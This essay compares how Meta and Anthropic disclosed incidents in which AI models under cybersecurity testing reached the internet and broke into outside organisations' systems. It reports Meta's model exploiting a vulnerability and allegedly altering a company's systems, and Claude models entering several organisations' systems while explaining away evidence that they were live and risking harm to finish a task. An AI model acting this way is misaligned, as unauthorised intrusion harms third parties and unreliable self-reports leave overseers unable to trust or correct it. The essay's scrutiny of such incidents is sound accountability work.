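CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta's August 2026 statement about the break-in by its model Muse Spark 1.1. The statement began with "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an independent testing company, and said this error had "inadvertently allowed" the model to reach the internet. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey, reporting for Reuters, quote Meta as saying that the model exploited a vulnerability "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies".

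The statement is more informative than the remarks about March. It names the party that made the configuration error and says plainly that the model broke into something. But it mentions no failure by Meta, such as failing to check the test environment or monitor the test. The comparison with other companies may be accurate, but it makes the incident sound routine.

Meta was also less forthcoming than the date of the statement suggests. The Information had reported the break-in earlier the same day, citing unnamed sources. Its report included a claim that the model had changed the company's internal systems. Meta's quoted statement doesn't mention any changes.

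Irregular, the testing company that Anthropic had also used, told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Meta called it a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic called it "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and listed checks that both sides could have made.

Meta told Osmonbekov that it would publish "a full retrospective once we have all the facts". It does not appear to have done so by early December, four months later. A long investigation could explain some of the delay, but Anthropic published a first account within eight days of starting its review and a much deeper one by September.

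### Senator Blunt Rochester's questions

Blunt Rochester's letter to Mark Zuckerberg about the August incident thanks Meta for sharing its preliminary findings, then asks for most of what the statement left out. Among other things, the senator wanted to know:

- when the model first did something unauthorised, when Meta noticed, and when it contained the problem and notified the company affected;
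- whether the teams followed Meta's approval and risk-assessment procedures, and what accountability measures followed any deviation;
- who at Meta may approve running a model with reduced safeguards;
- whether staff monitored the tests in real time, and if not, why automatic systems did not stop the model;
- what Meta has changed, and by when.

The letter does not mention the March incident, but nearly all of its questions could be put to Meta about it with minor rewording. The questions about approval are especially useful because they would help identify the people who made decisions before the incident, whom Clayton's remarks left out. They also apply even if nobody broke a rule, because the procedures were at fault if the teams followed them all and the incident still happened.

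Senator Blunt Rochester asked for a written reply by 7 September, and none appears to be public. A senator's letter does not by itself compel a company to answer, which may be why hers also calls for federal disclosure requirements.

### Anthropic's accounts of its own models

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of this kind. The first version, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. It gives the dates when Anthropic began its review, stopped its tests, found the incidents, and notified Irregular and the organisations. Anthropic also says that better checks before the tests, live monitoring, or closer reading of the logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

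Near the end, Anthropic invokes "a blameless postmortem culture" and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic was careful to say only that it would look first at what it could repair itself, not that Irregular was faultless. In March, Meta could have written the same sentence about the engineer without conceding that nobody else had made a mistake.

In its July report, Anthropic blamed itself more than its models. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the models had done roughly what it wanted in a badly configured environment. In September, Anthropic revised this view and judged that the models' conduct had been misaligned, because they had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It wrote that it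 should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It also disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

| | Meta on the March exposure | Meta on the August test | Anthropic, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | None | None in its quoted statement | Dates for the review, discovery and notifications |
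| The AI's conduct | Only provided a response | Exploited a vulnerability, as other companies' models had | Misaligned: biased reasoning and recklessness |
| The company's own failings | None | None | Missing checks, and reliance on largely one layer of defence |
| Others' failings | The engineer should have checked | Irregular misconfigured the test | Irregular could also have checked more |
| Changes | None announced | A retrospective promised | New monitoring, stronger isolation, rules for testers |
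| Correction of earlier claims | None | None known | Withdrew its claim about what the models believed |
| Outside investigation | None announced | None announced | An agreement with the evaluator METR, initially for eight weeks |

Anthropic's post of 31 August also shows how to report human error without creating a scapegoat. Anthropic says some of its reviewers dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use too long. It names nobody and says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Clayton's remark about the engineer also reported a human error but included no comparable corrective step.

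The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta. Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems, so it had to contact the victims and could hardly keep the matter private. The March exposure stayed inside Meta, and a full description of the weakness might have helped attackers. Anthropic also supports a coordinated slowdown in AI development and says so in the September assessment, so a frank report of its models' dangers helps its political case as well as its reputation. Anthropic chose what to publish, and it acknowledges that its ratings of each model's conduct are subjective.

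Meta could have given a timeline, the number of people affected and a list of changes for the March incident without describing the weakness in detail. Anthropic's first account was wrong on an important point, but the company was able to correct the error because its original claim was specific.
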